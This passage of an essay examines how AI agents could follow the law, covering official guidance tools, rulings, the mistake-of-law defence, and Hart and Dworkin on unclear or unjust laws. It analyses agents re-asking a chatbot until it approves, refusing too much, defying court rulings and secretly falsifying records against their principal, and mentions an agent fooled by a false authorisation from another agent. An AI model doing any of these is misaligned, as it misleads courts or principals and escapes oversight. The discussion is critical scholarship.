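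Official guidance has the authority that a model's own reading of the law lacks, but it often departs from the law. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for clear and simple official explanations of complicated law. Their best-known example is the Interactive Tax Assistant, which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced in 2010. It leads the taxpayer through a fixed series of questions to an answer. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky 2023) reports that it received over five million visits in 2020 and that it handles simple matters such as filing deadlines well.

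The tool does worse with a car salesman who wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of an MBA. He answers that his job doesn't require the degree, and after a few more questions the tool concludes that the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results, partly because the outcome depends on details the tool never asks about. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) adds that a 2017 tax law stopped employees from deducting such costs at all. In the version of the tool she discusses, this appears only as an afterthought to an answer that suggests the opposite.

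The tool can also lead people to pay tax they don't owe. A student's swimming scholarship depends on her being fit to compete, so her parents tell the tool that all of it is payment for services, and the tool classifies it as taxable. But the IRS itself ruled in 1977 that an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university does not cancel it when the student cannot take part. The tool does not ask whether the university would cancel it.

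One problem is that the questions look like ordinary English but have technical meanings. The MBA questions include whether the expense belonged to a trade or business "already established", and courts have had to work out what that means. The taxpayer therefore has to answer one legal question correctly before the tool can give him the right answer to another. An AI agent filling in the form for him would need to know the case law, and would then have little need for the tool.

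Guidance can also answer a question too narrowly. A permanent resident might want to spend eight months abroad, for instance to nurse a sick relative. Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, would tell her that an absence of less than a year does not usually affect permanent residence. That is correct, but an absence of more than six months may interrupt the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen. She would find that warning only by following a link that does not look important. Blank and Osofsky point out that a lawyer might have considered the wider consequences.

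The form of the guidance matters as well as its content. Cauble gave two groups the same story about a man with breathing difficulties who leaves a smoky city on his doctor's advice and wonders whether he can deduct the cost of the trip. The law on this is uncertain. Of the 176 people who read the IRS's written guidance, 77 percent concluded that he could not. Of the 174 who answered the automated tool's questions, only 53 percent reached that conclusion. The tool's clearest statement about such trips was that a doctor's advice is not enough, but it showed this only to people who had answered an earlier question a certain way.

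UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) summarises a talk in which Osofsky explained how these errors arise. Two or three people typically build and maintain a tool that millions use, and changes in the law do not always reach them. Agencies judge their tools mainly by user satisfaction and by how often the tool replies "I don't know", which encourages definite answers where the law has none.

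Taxpayers follow answers from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant at their own risk. Blank and Osofsky explain that these answers don't bind the IRS in an audit and aren't on the exclusive list of authorities that a taxpayer can cite to show a "reasonable basis" for his position. Cauble thinks relying on informal guidance can still help show good faith, though it didn't help a lawyer who blamed the instructions on a tax form. Blank and Osofsky proposed that agencies at least not penalize people who reasonably rely on automated advice. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted 20 of their recommendations but not that one.

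An AI agent may still be drawn to official summaries because they are short and easy to find. Human professionals are drawn to them too. When Cauble asked 143 tax preparers what they would consult to answer a client's question, 59 percent mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

The IRS tool mostly errs by leaving things out, but New York City's MyCity chatbot gave plainly false answers. The city launched it in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). When reporters tested it for The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), it told them that restaurants could refuse cash, although the city had passed a law against this in 2020, and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also suggested that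 landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and it could not give the minimum wage.

Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. The city improved some answers, seems to have narrowed the range of questions, and added a warning not to use the responses "as legal or professional advice" (THE CITY, 2024). In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026), and its page now sends visitors to the city's main website.

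Bad advice like this does the most harm to people who want to obey the law. A restaurant owner who cared only about fines would have asked how often inspectors visit, and the chatbot's answer about cash would hardly have mattered to him. An owner who wanted to comply and believed the chatbot would have broken the law. An AI agent modelled on the puzzled man has the same weakness, and it could stop taking cash in every branch of a restaurant chain at once.

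### Rulings and no-action letters

Some government bodies will give a person an answer about his own plans and stand by it. The IRS does this through letter rulings, which Cauble contrasts with the agency's automated tool. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction, discusses the relevant law, explains how he thinks the IRS should treat the transaction, and pays a fee. If the IRS agrees, it sends him a ruling that he can generally rely on, provided he disclosed all the relevant facts and then does what he described. If he left out a relevant fact, he loses that protection whether the omission was innocent or deliberate. This condition would suit AI agents, because nobody would have to work out why an agent left something out.

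The taxpayer should also ask before he acts. If the transaction was already complete when he asked, the IRS may revoke the ruling retroactively. He then owes the extra tax and interest, though the ruling may still protect him from penalties.

Other agencies publish advisory opinions. The US Federal Election Commission, for example, must answer a written request about a specific plan, normally within sixty days, and anyone who acts on the opinion in good faith is safe from the penalties in the election finance statute. A no-action letter gives less protection. Usually, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, write that they would not recommend enforcement if a company does what it has described. Courts and private investors can still disagree. The bad man learns from the letter what he most wants to know, but the puzzled man still has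 to judge whether the staff think his plan is lawful or just not worth pursuing.

These procedures were designed for people who ask occasionally about something important. An AI agent could draft a request in minutes, but officials would still need weeks or months to reply, and many requests from agents would slow replies to everyone. An agent can read the published rulings that other taxpayers have received to learn how the IRS saw their facts, but those rulings would not protect the agent's principal, because a letter ruling covers only the taxpayer who asked for it.

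### Relying on an official statement

When official advice turns out to be wrong, American criminal law sometimes excuses the person who followed it. The usual rule is that a mistake about the law is no defence. The American Law Institute made a narrow exception in section 2.04(3) of its Model Penal Code, which it published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Ignorance or mistake of law; belief that conduct not legally prohibited* follows it closely. A defendant has to show that he believed his conduct was lawful, and that he reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved invalid or wrong. Four kinds of statement count:

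- a statute or other enactment
- a judicial decision, opinion or judgment
- an administrative order or grant of permission
- an official interpretation by the officer or body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question

The Model Penal Code also excuses people who did not know of a law because the government had not published it or otherwise made it reasonably available. Illinois has a similar provision (*720 ILCS 5/4-8*). Some states have limited the exception for relying on official statements to written ones or to advice from particular officers, and others have rejected it altogether.

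*When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, a passage from a criminal law treatise, gives two reasons for the exception that excuses someone who follows a mistaken official interpretation of the law. She has obeyed the law as a proper authority explained it to her, which is what we want people to do. It would also be unfair for the government to authorise an act and then prosecute someone for it. The exception therefore protects the puzzled man when an official gives him the wrong answer.

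The mistake-of-law defence does not protect the puzzled citizen if he relied on his own reading of the law. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), a federal corrections officer had carried a loaded pistol into a Manhattan social club. He argued that the wording of New York's exemption for peace officers was ambiguous and that he had reasonably read it as covering him. The state's highest court rejected the defence. Judge Bellacosa, writing for the court, called it "a very narrow escape valve". He also quoted Holmes, who thought that the larger interest in making people know and obey the law outweighed justice to the individual.

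Courts do not appear to have considered whether a company could claim this defence if its AI agent had relied on the official statement. Being a company would not rule out the defence, since the definitions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* include corporations among "persons" where relevant. The source of the agent's information would matter most. If a restaurant chain's agent obtained a written interpretation of the tipping rules from the state labour department, the chain would have the kind of statement the defence requires. If the agent had read the statute for itself, the chain would be in the same position as the officer in *Marrero*. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that wrong advice from a lawyer does not count either. A chain that relied on MyCity would have a weak case, because the city had warned users not to treat the answers as legal advice, and a general chatbot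 may not be the body responsible for the law on tips.

The defence also requires a belief that the conduct was lawful, and it is unclear whose belief that would be. If a manager read the labour department's letter and then set up the agent to follow it, the company could rely on the manager's belief. If only the agent read the letter, a prosecutor could say that nobody at the company held that belief. The company could reply, using O'Keefe's Fictive Approach, that a human clerk who had read the same letter would have held it. Fairness also favours the company, since the government authorised the conduct whether a clerk or a program read the letter.

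For some offences, the company may not need an official statement. England (2024), in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law*, observes that criminal offences increasingly raise the question of whether a defendant must have been at fault about the law. Where an offence requires such fault, an honest mistake about the law, whatever its source, may be enough to avoid guilt.

A court would also ask whether the reliance was reasonable. An agent can repeat a question until it gets the answer it wants, which few people would have the patience to do. If an official chatbot wrongly approved a practice in one reply out of twenty, and its replies were independent, an agent that asked fifty times would have a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one approval. It could then save that reply and discard the rest. A company that wants to claim good faith should therefore keep a complete record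 of its agent's questions. Even a sound claim would help only against a prosecution, and most people an agent might wrong, such as customers or competitors, would sue for damages instead.

### Lawyers and developers

A lawyer can ask what her client is trying to achieve, which the tax tool cannot do. If she gets the law wrong, her client still answers to the state, though he may be able to recover his losses from her. According to the Lawfare workshop proceedings, a law-following agent should sometimes consult human lawyers, but doing so for every legal question would make it dramatically less efficient. A developer therefore has to decide which questions justify consulting a lawyer.

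Professional advice can also be wrong more often than one would expect. Cauble cites a study of 3,457 American tax returns filed in 1999 that claimed a credit for low earners. The IRS changed the amount of the credit on 51 percent of self-prepared returns, 45 percent of those prepared by accountants and lawyers, and 72 percent of those prepared by enrolled agents, who are federally licensed tax specialists. People with complicated affairs may be more likely to pay for help, so these figures are not a fair test of skill, but they are a reason for an AI agent not to treat a professional's answer as certain.

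The developer's own rules are the easiest source to obtain, since they come with the model. They are also the least specific to the case at hand, because the developer wrote them before anyone knew the facts and often for users all over the world. A rule such as "comply with applicable laws" makes the agent willing to obey the law without informing it of what the law requires. A more specific rule gives clearer guidance, but it may forbid things that are legal in some places and allow things that are illegal in others. He and colleagues point out that legislatures leave records of their debates and that higher courts correct the interpretations of lower ones. The principles that AI companies write for their models have nothing comparable, so an agent that finds two of its developer's rules in conflict has no equivalent of an appeal court to consult.

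A company that deploys an AI system may be liable for its mistakes. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a German medical practice liable after its website chatbot allegedly gave patients false information. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. A Canadian decision had reached the same conclusion in 2024. These cases concern statements to consumers about a business, but they suggest that a company whose agent misinforms a customer about the law will not avoid liability by blaming the software.

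### A principal who wants a particular answer

The principal is the source an agent consults most often, and the only one in the table that regularly has a stake in the answer. A shop owner who wants to send a promotion might tell his agent that everyone on the list has consented, that the law doesn't require consent, or that the regulator has given him an exemption. The agent should treat each of these claims differently.

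Whether the customers consented is a question of fact, and the owner is likely to know more about it than the agent. An agent that refused to believe its principal about ordinary facts would be useless, so it has to accept most of what he says about them unless something contradicts it. If he lied, he is responsible for the result. The agent should not defer to him in the same way about the law, because he has no special knowledge of the statute and the agent can read it. A claim that the regulator has granted an exemption falls between the two. The agent can ask for the document and check it with the regulator, as the agent in the Hugging Face attack could have checked before accepting another agent's claim that authorisation had arrived.

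A principal can mislead the agent about the law without lying, by influencing its other sources. He can choose the database it searches, hire the lawyer it consults and decide which facts the lawyer hears. He can also instruct the agent to read statutes narrowly, and results from He and colleagues suggest that this alone could change the verdict. None of this would look like an order to break the law, so the agent might refuse every openly illegal instruction and still do what the principal wanted.

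Official guidance offers similar opportunities. In an example that Cauble takes from Blank and Osofsky, an aspiring fashion model buys artificial teeth to improve her appearance. The Interactive Tax Assistant treats the cost of artificial teeth as a deductible medical expense, although her purchase is purely cosmetic. She might honestly believe that the answer covers her, or she might suspect that it doesn't and claim the deduction anyway. Cauble notes that it can be hard to tell which. An AI agent preparing her return would know only that she had bought the teeth and that an official source allowed the deduction. If it asked why she had bought them, she would have to either admit that the purpose was cosmetic or lie to get the deduction.

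The difficulty is greatest when the principal is the government, because the government has an interest in how the law is read and also issues the official interpretations. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes legal opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. In 2002 it issued an opinion on the interrogation of prisoners that defined torture very narrowly, and in 2004 it withdrew that opinion. A human interrogator who followed the advice could say he had relied on an official statement of the law. An AI agent in his place would have received both its instructions and its account of the law from the same administration. If its developers had told it to accept any official interpretation, it would have had no reason to refuse.

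A developer can reduce the principal's influence by having the agent look up the law in a source the principal does not control and record where each answer came from. The agent also needs to be suspicious only of instructions that might fall short of what the law requires. If a landlord tells it to give tenants forty-eight hours' notice before a visit, and the law requires only twenty-four, it can comply without checking. It should look up the rule when he says that no notice is necessary.

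## What a willing agent does when the law is unclear

An agent can consult honest and competent sources and still not learn whether it may do something, because nobody with authority has decided the question yet. A willing agent then has to choose how to act without an answer.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart imagines a rule banning vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are plainly vehicles. Bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars share some features with a car and lack others, and no convention among English speakers settles whether the word "vehicle" covers them. Hart called this feature of general words open texture, meaning that they clearly apply in some cases but their application is unsettled in others.

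Hart thought that careful drafting could shrink the margin but never remove it. Rules for interpreting statutes can't remove it either, because they too use general words that need interpreting. He saw two human limits behind the trouble with words, which he put down to our being "men, not gods": lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. The council that banned vehicles chose quiet over the convenience of motorists. It never thought about children with electric toy cars, so it made no choice between quiet and their fun. Somebody has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives, and doing so makes the rule's aim more definite.

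Suppose an AI agent plans routes for a company whose knee-high robots deliver lunches, and the shortest route crosses the park. A lawyer can tell the agent that the robot is like a car in having wheels and a motor, and like a toy in its size and speed. If Hart is right, she can't tell it whether the by-law forbids the robot, because that depends on a choice nobody has made. The puzzled man would do his duty if someone told him what it was, but in a case like this it may not be settled yet.

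A developer could avoid the problem by defining "vehicle" in advance as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart called this formalism. It makes the rule predictable, but it settles future cases before anyone knows what they will involve. The developer's definition would ban motorised wheelchairs from the park, which the council almost certainly didn't want.

Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart about how often the law leaves a question unanswered. In *No right answer*, he observed that lawyers talk as though a contract must be either valid or invalid, even when they can't agree which. Suppose a statute invalidates sacrilegious contracts, and people disagree about whether signing a contract on a Sunday makes it sacrilegious. Hart would say that a judge has to choose. Dworkin would have the judge look to the principles that best justify the statute and the surrounding law, and he thought these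 would nearly always favour one answer.

The dispute matters less to the delivery agent than to a philosopher, because even if Dworkin is right, the agent can't prove that it has found the right answer, and a court may disagree with it. The two views differ mainly in how they describe a company that sends its robots through the park in good faith and then loses in court. Dworkin would say the company had probably been breaking the law all along, while Hart would say the court made the law more definite and then applied it to what the company had already done.

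Many legal philosophers hold that officials may decide either way when the wording of a law is indeterminate. In *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion*, Asgeirsson argues that this is hard to reconcile with another plausible idea, that people can know all the reasons for their actions. Whatever the solution, that freedom belongs to officials, and a route-planning agent has no power to settle what the by-law means for everyone else.

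The agent can still reason as a good official would. Shaw explains in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that Hart, in a 1956 paper, placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. A person exercising it decides on principle and not on a whim. The delivery agent could ask what the ban is for, whether a slow and silent robot would disturb anyone, and whether walkers might trip over it. It should ignore the money its principal would save, since that has no bearing on what the by-law means.

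### Three ways to act on a doubtful law

Dworkin considered the citizen's position in a 1968 essay about people who refused on grounds of conscience to be drafted during the Vietnam War. The essay became the chapter on civil disobedience in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). The New York Review of Books' *Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013)* (2013) reprints his complaint that many people equated conscientious disobedience with lawlessness. He accepted that a society can't survive if it tolerates all disobedience, but saw no evidence that tolerating some would make it collapse.

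By a doubtful law Dworkin meant one about which lawyers can reasonably disagree over what a court should decide, usually because legal principles conflict. Alves (2015), in *Levando a desobediência a sério*, sets out the three courses that he thought such a law leaves open to a citizen:

- He can assume the worst, obey, and try to change the law through politics.
- He can follow his own judgement until a court rules against him, and then obey.
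- He can follow his own judgement even after the ruling.

Dworkin defended the citizen who persists after the ruling. He argued that if everyone assumed an unclear law forbade what they wanted to do, society would lose its main means of challenging laws on moral grounds, and its laws would grow less fair over time. He also thought citizens need not always give way to a court, because courts sometimes reverse themselves and obeying in the meantime can irreparably harm someone's conscience. For example, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that a public school could expel children who refused for religious reasons to salute the flag, then reversed itself in 1943. Children who gave in after the first ruling would have spent three years doing what they believed was idolatry.

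He attached conditions to this freedom. According to Alves, the citizen should remember that sensible people may disagree about his rights, claim no more than he can in good faith, and not violate the rights of others. The citizen should also consider the courts' decisions when he forms his own view.

An AI agent differs from Dworkin's citizen because thousands of copies may act on the same reading of a law. Suppose 10,000 copies of the delivery agent plan routes in 500 towns with similar by-laws. If they all assume the worst, the strictest reading of "vehicle" becomes the practice in every town, although no council chose it. No company is prosecuted or has a reason to sue, so no court considers the question. Dworkin's worry about losing the chance to test laws is more serious here than it was for people, because people vary in boldness and somebody usually tries. Assuming the worst is still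 sensible when a mistake could seriously injure someone. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether a pesticide is permitted beside a school should not spray it while the question is open.

If the copies follow their own judgement until a court rules, 10,000 robots may enter the parks on the morning of a software update. A court might need a year to hear the first case. By then companies would have bought more robots and customers would expect quick lunches, so a council that wanted quiet parks would have to take away a service people were used to. But the copies are easier to correct than human citizens, because the developer can stop every robot on the day a court rules, provided it notices the decision and works out which towns the ruling covers.

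A single company could test the by-law at much less cost by telling the council its plan and then sending one robot through one park. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, lists breaking a law to bring a test case before the courts among the forms of dissent that a theory of civil disobedience has to distinguish. The principal should decide whether to bring such a case, since he would pay the lawyers and the fine. The other copies could stay out of the parks until the court ruled.

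Acting on its own reading of the law after a court has rejected that reading is the hardest course for an agent to justify. Dworkin's argument depends on what obedience would do to a person's conscience, and an agent that wants a shorter route to an office block has nothing comparable at stake. Its principal would also have a reason to want an agent that thought the courts mistaken whenever a ruling cost him money. A dissenting citizen adds something to public argument because other people can see that he cares enough to take the risk. When thousands of copies of an agent repeat the same argument, each further copy adds only another breach. Hart's cricketers could complain about the scorer and still play to his score. Similarly, the agent can tell its principal that the ruling looks wrong and help him draft an appeal while keeping the robots out of the park.

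Under this answer, if someone like the draft resisters Dworkin defended lost in court, a law-following agent would not help them with any step that broke the law. Anyone who thinks Dworkin was right about those men has to count that as a drawback.

### When to ask

Often the agent can reduce its doubt by asking someone, and it has to judge whether the answer is worth paying for. Suppose a festival offers the delivery company a 50,000-dollar contract to serve food in the park. The agent estimates a 30 percent chance that using the robots there is unlawful. The developer has told it never to act when the risk of a breach is above 5 percent. A legal opinion costs 2,000 dollars.

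Without advice the agent has to turn the contract down. If an adviser always gave the right answer, there would be a 70 percent chance of hearing that the plan was lawful, and asking would be worth

0.7 × 50,000 − 2,000 = 33,000 dollars.

If q is the chance of illegality, asking is worth the fee when (1 − q) × 50,000 is more than 2,000, that is, when q is below 96 percent. The agent can go ahead without asking when q is 5 percent or less. It should therefore ask when q is between 5 and 96 percent, a wide range because the fee is small compared with the value of the contract.

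Real advisers make mistakes, as the tax preparers and chatbots in the last section did. Suppose the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, whether the plan is lawful or not. She will say "lawful" when it is lawful in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of cases, and when it is unlawful in 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. The risk that remains after she says "lawful" is

0.03 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 4.5 percent.

| How often the adviser is right | "Lawful", correctly | "Lawful", wrongly | Risk after hearing "lawful" | What the agent does |
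|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% | Acts |
| 90% | 63% | 3% | 4.5% | Acts |
| 80% | 56% | 6% | 9.7% | Abstains |

The agent needs an adviser who is right about 89 percent of the time. If she is right only 80 percent of the time, it will turn the contract down whatever she says, so it shouldn't pay her. If it also consulted a second adviser who was equally fallible, both said "lawful", and their mistakes were independent, the risk that the contract was unlawful would fall to 2.6 percent (0.012 / 0.46), and the agent could act. But two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so an agent learns very little by checking its reading with a copy of itself.

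In this calculation the profit determines only whether advice is worth buying. The 5 percent limit would stay the same if the contract were worth 5 million dollars, whereas a bad man would accept more risk for more money, as he did in the steel auction. A developer might reasonably set different limits for different laws, for example a far lower limit for an act that could kill somebody than for a breach of a parks by-law.

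The 30 percent estimate can mean two things. If the by-law has a settled meaning that the agent hasn't found, the figure measures the agent's ignorance, which a good lawyer can reduce. If nobody has decided whether delivery robots are vehicles, the figure is a forecast of what a court would choose, and a lawyer can only make it more accurate. The agent would then do better to ask somebody who has the power to decide. If the council can grant a permit for the festival, the permit would be as good as a perfect adviser's answer, because it makes the plan lawful.

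Hart described lawmakers who plan for this kind of doubt. They may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and set up an agency to decide, after hearing both sides, what those words mean for each industry. He thought it might be best to withhold penalties until the agency has decided. A willing agent in such an industry knows whom to ask, and its principal risks no punishment while the agent waits for a decision.

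The calculation also changes when many agents rely on the same advice. Suppose 1,000 companies in different towns each receive a festival offer, and each company's agent acts on advice that leaves a 4.5 percent risk of breaking the law. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, about 45 companies will break the law. If all the agents rely on one legal model reading the same wording, there is a 4.5 percent chance that all 1,000 will break the law and a 95.5 percent chance that none will. The average is the same, but one mistake now affects every town. A developer whose model runs everywhere should therefore be more cautious about a shared reading of the law than a single company needs to be.

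Sharing questions can also be much cheaper. If the 1,000 companies split the cost of one opinion, each pays 2 dollars, and the agent can ask about contracts it would otherwise have turned down. But shared advice works only when the facts and the by-laws are alike, and official assurances such as tax rulings usually protect only the person who asked for them.

### Refusing too much

A willing agent can also become a nuisance. If there is a 30 percent chance that a deal is unlawful and legal advice costs 2,000 dollars, the advice is worth buying only for deals above about 2,860 dollars (2,000 / 0.7). The agent turns down every smaller deal, although seven in ten of them are lawful. A café owner with hundreds of small decisions a week would soon tire of the refusals, and if the agent brought every doubt to her instead, she might as well do the work herself. She would probably switch to an agent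 that asked fewer questions, perhaps because it cared less about whether its actions were lawful.

Such refusals can themselves break the law. The workshop proceedings that Lawfare published describe an agent that learns in training to use a proxy for a protected characteristic when it decides whom to refuse. It might learn the statistic that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. Even though nobody would have instructed it to do this, a court could find unlawful discrimination, especially under laws that prohibit discriminatory effects without requiring intent.

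An agent can also go too far by obeying a rule literally. Read word for word, the rule against vehicles in the park would stop an ambulance from reaching a man who had collapsed beside the pond. Other rules outlive their purpose. Suppose a town once required every shop to keep a bucket of sand by the door in case of fire, and nobody repealed the rule when sprinklers came in. An agent that orders supplies for a thousand shops could buy a thousand buckets that nobody needs. Complying does no great harm, and the agent has no authority to declare the rule void, but it should tell the shopkeepers that the rule looks obsolete and let them take the matter to the council.

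Strict obedience causes more trouble where lawmakers counted on lax enforcement, as with the taxi and the ten-minute parking limit. The workshop's participants discussed this as automated compliance, which means building obedience into a system so that officials don't have to catch violations afterwards. Lawfare compares this to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. The proceedings cite news reports of cameras in Devon and Cornwall that caught 590 people without seat belts, and of a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it issued millions in fines.

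Suppose a street has a limit of 30 miles an hour, but most drivers do 34 and the police stop nobody below 35. An AI-driven taxi that keeps to the limit takes 20 minutes to travel ten miles, while the other cars take just under 18. One slow taxi hardly matters, but if half the cars kept to 30, traffic would be slower than people are used to, and perhaps slower than the council wanted when it set the limit.

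People's dislike of speed cameras is weak evidence that they would dislike such a taxi. Cameras annoy drivers by fining them, often for something everybody else was doing too, and they take away leeway that drivers had come to expect. The taxi's passenger loses two minutes but gets no fine, and pedestrians are safer.

The developer could instead programme the taxi to drive at 34, as people do. Passengers would like this, but the developer would then be deciding how far to exceed the limit and, by the same logic, which other laws to bend. To set the speed, it would have to ask how far over the limit a driver can go before the police react, which is the bad man's question. The police tolerance is guidance for officials, which Dan-Cohen would call a decision rule, while the limit on the sign is still addressed to drivers. If 30 proves too slow once cars obey it, the council can change the sign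 to 34. Until then the taxi should do 30, except where the law itself excuses speeding, as it may when a passenger is bleeding to death.

The proceedings reach a different conclusion about obedience in general: law-following agents should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. They mention privacy law as well as traffic. Some scholars have studied what would happen if officials or private claimants automatically checked every website for breaches of Europe's data protection rules, which regulators have enforced selectively. Such checks could lead to neglected rules being enforced more aggressively than legislators intended. The proceedings also cite an article by Bart Custers, who argues that perfect enforcement impedes the development of legal systems. His concern is close to Dworkin's, because people cannot test a law if they are unable to break it.

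Legislators can solve the problem for rules as clear as a speed limit by writing down the tolerance they want. But they can't do that for every rule at once, and a sudden switch to strict compliance could hurt people before the rules were amended. For example, a small charity might have always filed a certain form a week late, with the regulator's tacit consent, and its new bookkeeping agent might refuse to make any payments until the form is filed. The agent could instead obey the law without enforcing it against the charity, by filing the form as soon as possible, filing it on time from then on, and continuing to make payments that are lawful in themselves.

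The proceedings also discuss whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist, since the two would treat the ambulance differently. The discussion there also covers rules that divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and companies. There are many of these, and somebody has to decide how an agent reads them when the wording allows more than one reading. If a developer decides this for every copy of its agent, it decides for everybody, including the consumers or companies who lose by that reading and had no say in it.

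### Standards that call for judgement

Lawmakers sometimes use vague words on purpose. Drivers must take "due care" and employers must act "reasonably", and Hart explained why no one could replace such standards with a list of specific acts. Stopping, looking and listening is usually good practice at a crossing, but it may not be enough, and it is useless where looking couldn't reveal the danger. Lawmakers can forbid killing with a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because killing matters so much that few circumstances change our view of it. The care people should take varies too much with the situation for a rule like that. They therefore have to judge for themselves what the situation requires, and they may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they judged wrongly.

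In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, Waldron (2011) argues that vague standards can still guide people, which would include a puzzled man who wants to be told his duty. His main example is an Ohio statute, at issue in *State v. Schaeffer* (1917), that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. The statute set no numerical limit, but it directed drivers to work out what speed suited the circumstances. A driver who slows down because children are playing on the pavement has followed it. Waldron thinks such a standard respects people's capacity to reason as much as a precise rule does, though in a different way.

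The argument about guidance applies to AI agents, though the argument about respect may not, since an agent can consider the rain, the width of the road and the children on the pavement. A vague standard may even suit such an agent better than a number does. Under such a standard, the taxi that holds to 30 on an empty road at dawn would also have to slow to 15 outside a school at closing time, and its builders could not excuse a failure to slow by citing the posted limit.

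In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, Waldron (2016) acknowledges a weakness of vague standards. A person applies the standard when he acts, and the police and judges who apply it later may judge differently. Standards work best where there is good reason to expect these judgements to match. Most drivers and magistrates grew up using the same roads and have similar ideas about what is reasonable. An AI agent learned its ideas differently, so somebody has to check whether they match those of the people who will judge its actions.

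An evaluator could test whether an agent recognises negligence by giving it the facts of decided cases, without the outcomes, and comparing its answers with the courts'. Lawfare reports that the workshop began from a similar question, how well language models match human judgements of what is reasonable. Social scientists call the use of models in place of human respondents "silicon sampling", and they know that models reflect the views of most populations imperfectly. An agent might do well on ordinary road accidents but badly on questions where local customs differ, such as how much noise a neighbour has to put up with.

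Running many copies of the same agent helps in one respect. When a court tells a human driver that 25 was too fast outside a school, most other drivers never hear about it, but a developer can apply the same ruling to every taxi it runs. The standard then becomes more precise with each case, as Hart described when he compared such precedents to rules made by an agency. But the taxis will also share any mistake the developer makes in reading the ruling.

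### Laws that are clear but unjust

So far the agent's difficulty has been finding out what the law requires. Suppose a legislature passes a statute ordering landlords to report every tenant who belongs to a banned church. The wording is clear, the courts have upheld it, and an agent that manages flats has the names on file. The puzzled man now knows what the law requires, but Hart's sentence about him leaves open what he does if the law is wicked. Elsewhere in *The Concept of Law*, Hart insisted that showing a rule to be legally valid does not settle whether anyone ought to obey it.

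In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin asked whether someone who admits that a law is valid therefore has a duty to obey it. According to Alves, Dworkin's answer is that citizens of a roughly just democracy have a general moral duty to obey even laws they want changed, because they owe it to their fellow citizens, who put up with laws they dislike for others' benefit. But a society that claims to recognise individual rights has to give up the idea that this duty holds in every case. Someone who breaks the law for reasons of conscience and then submits to trial and punishment shows that he still acknowledges the duty, even though something more important outweighed it.

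Rawls asked when the duty to comply with laws made by a majority stops binding people, given their right to defend their liberties and their duty to oppose injustice. He called this a crucial test for any theory of the moral basis of democracy. Both philosophers were thinking about citizens of largely just societies. An agent may work under a government that is not just, and it can't stand trial.

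Lawyers sometimes argue about whether a sufficiently evil statute is law at all. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, reports that Dworkin came to see this as close to a verbal dispute, because everyone agreed that a judge should not enforce such a statute, whatever she called it. But the answer matters for an agent that rules out every unlawful option. Such an agent must rule out keeping the names private if the statute about the church is law, but can still consider it if the statute is not. A developer who writes only "obey the law" leaves the agent to settle this question, which philosophers have argued about for centuries.

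Hart's puzzled citizen is compatible with several designs. One agent might hand over the names because the statute is valid. Another might treat the law only as a floor, as Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors recommend, but it would still face a conflict here, because the statute commands the harm and refusing is itself a breach. A third could refuse openly, tell the landlord why, and leave him to decide whether to report the tenants. It would deceive no one, and the landlord would still be responsible for what happened next. Deleting the names or sending false ones would protect the tenants better, but the agent would be working secretly against its principal and the state, based on its own moral judgement.

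Open refusal is the most attractive of these options to anyone who worries about both wicked laws and AI agents that are too sure of their own judgment. But its effect changes when many copies refuse. If one clerk won't report his neighbours, the statute stays in force and the landlord can find another clerk. If most landlords use the same model and every copy refuses, the statute may become impossible to carry out. Few people would regret that in the case of the banned church, but more might object if the developer decided that a rent cap was unjust and its agents stopped applying it.
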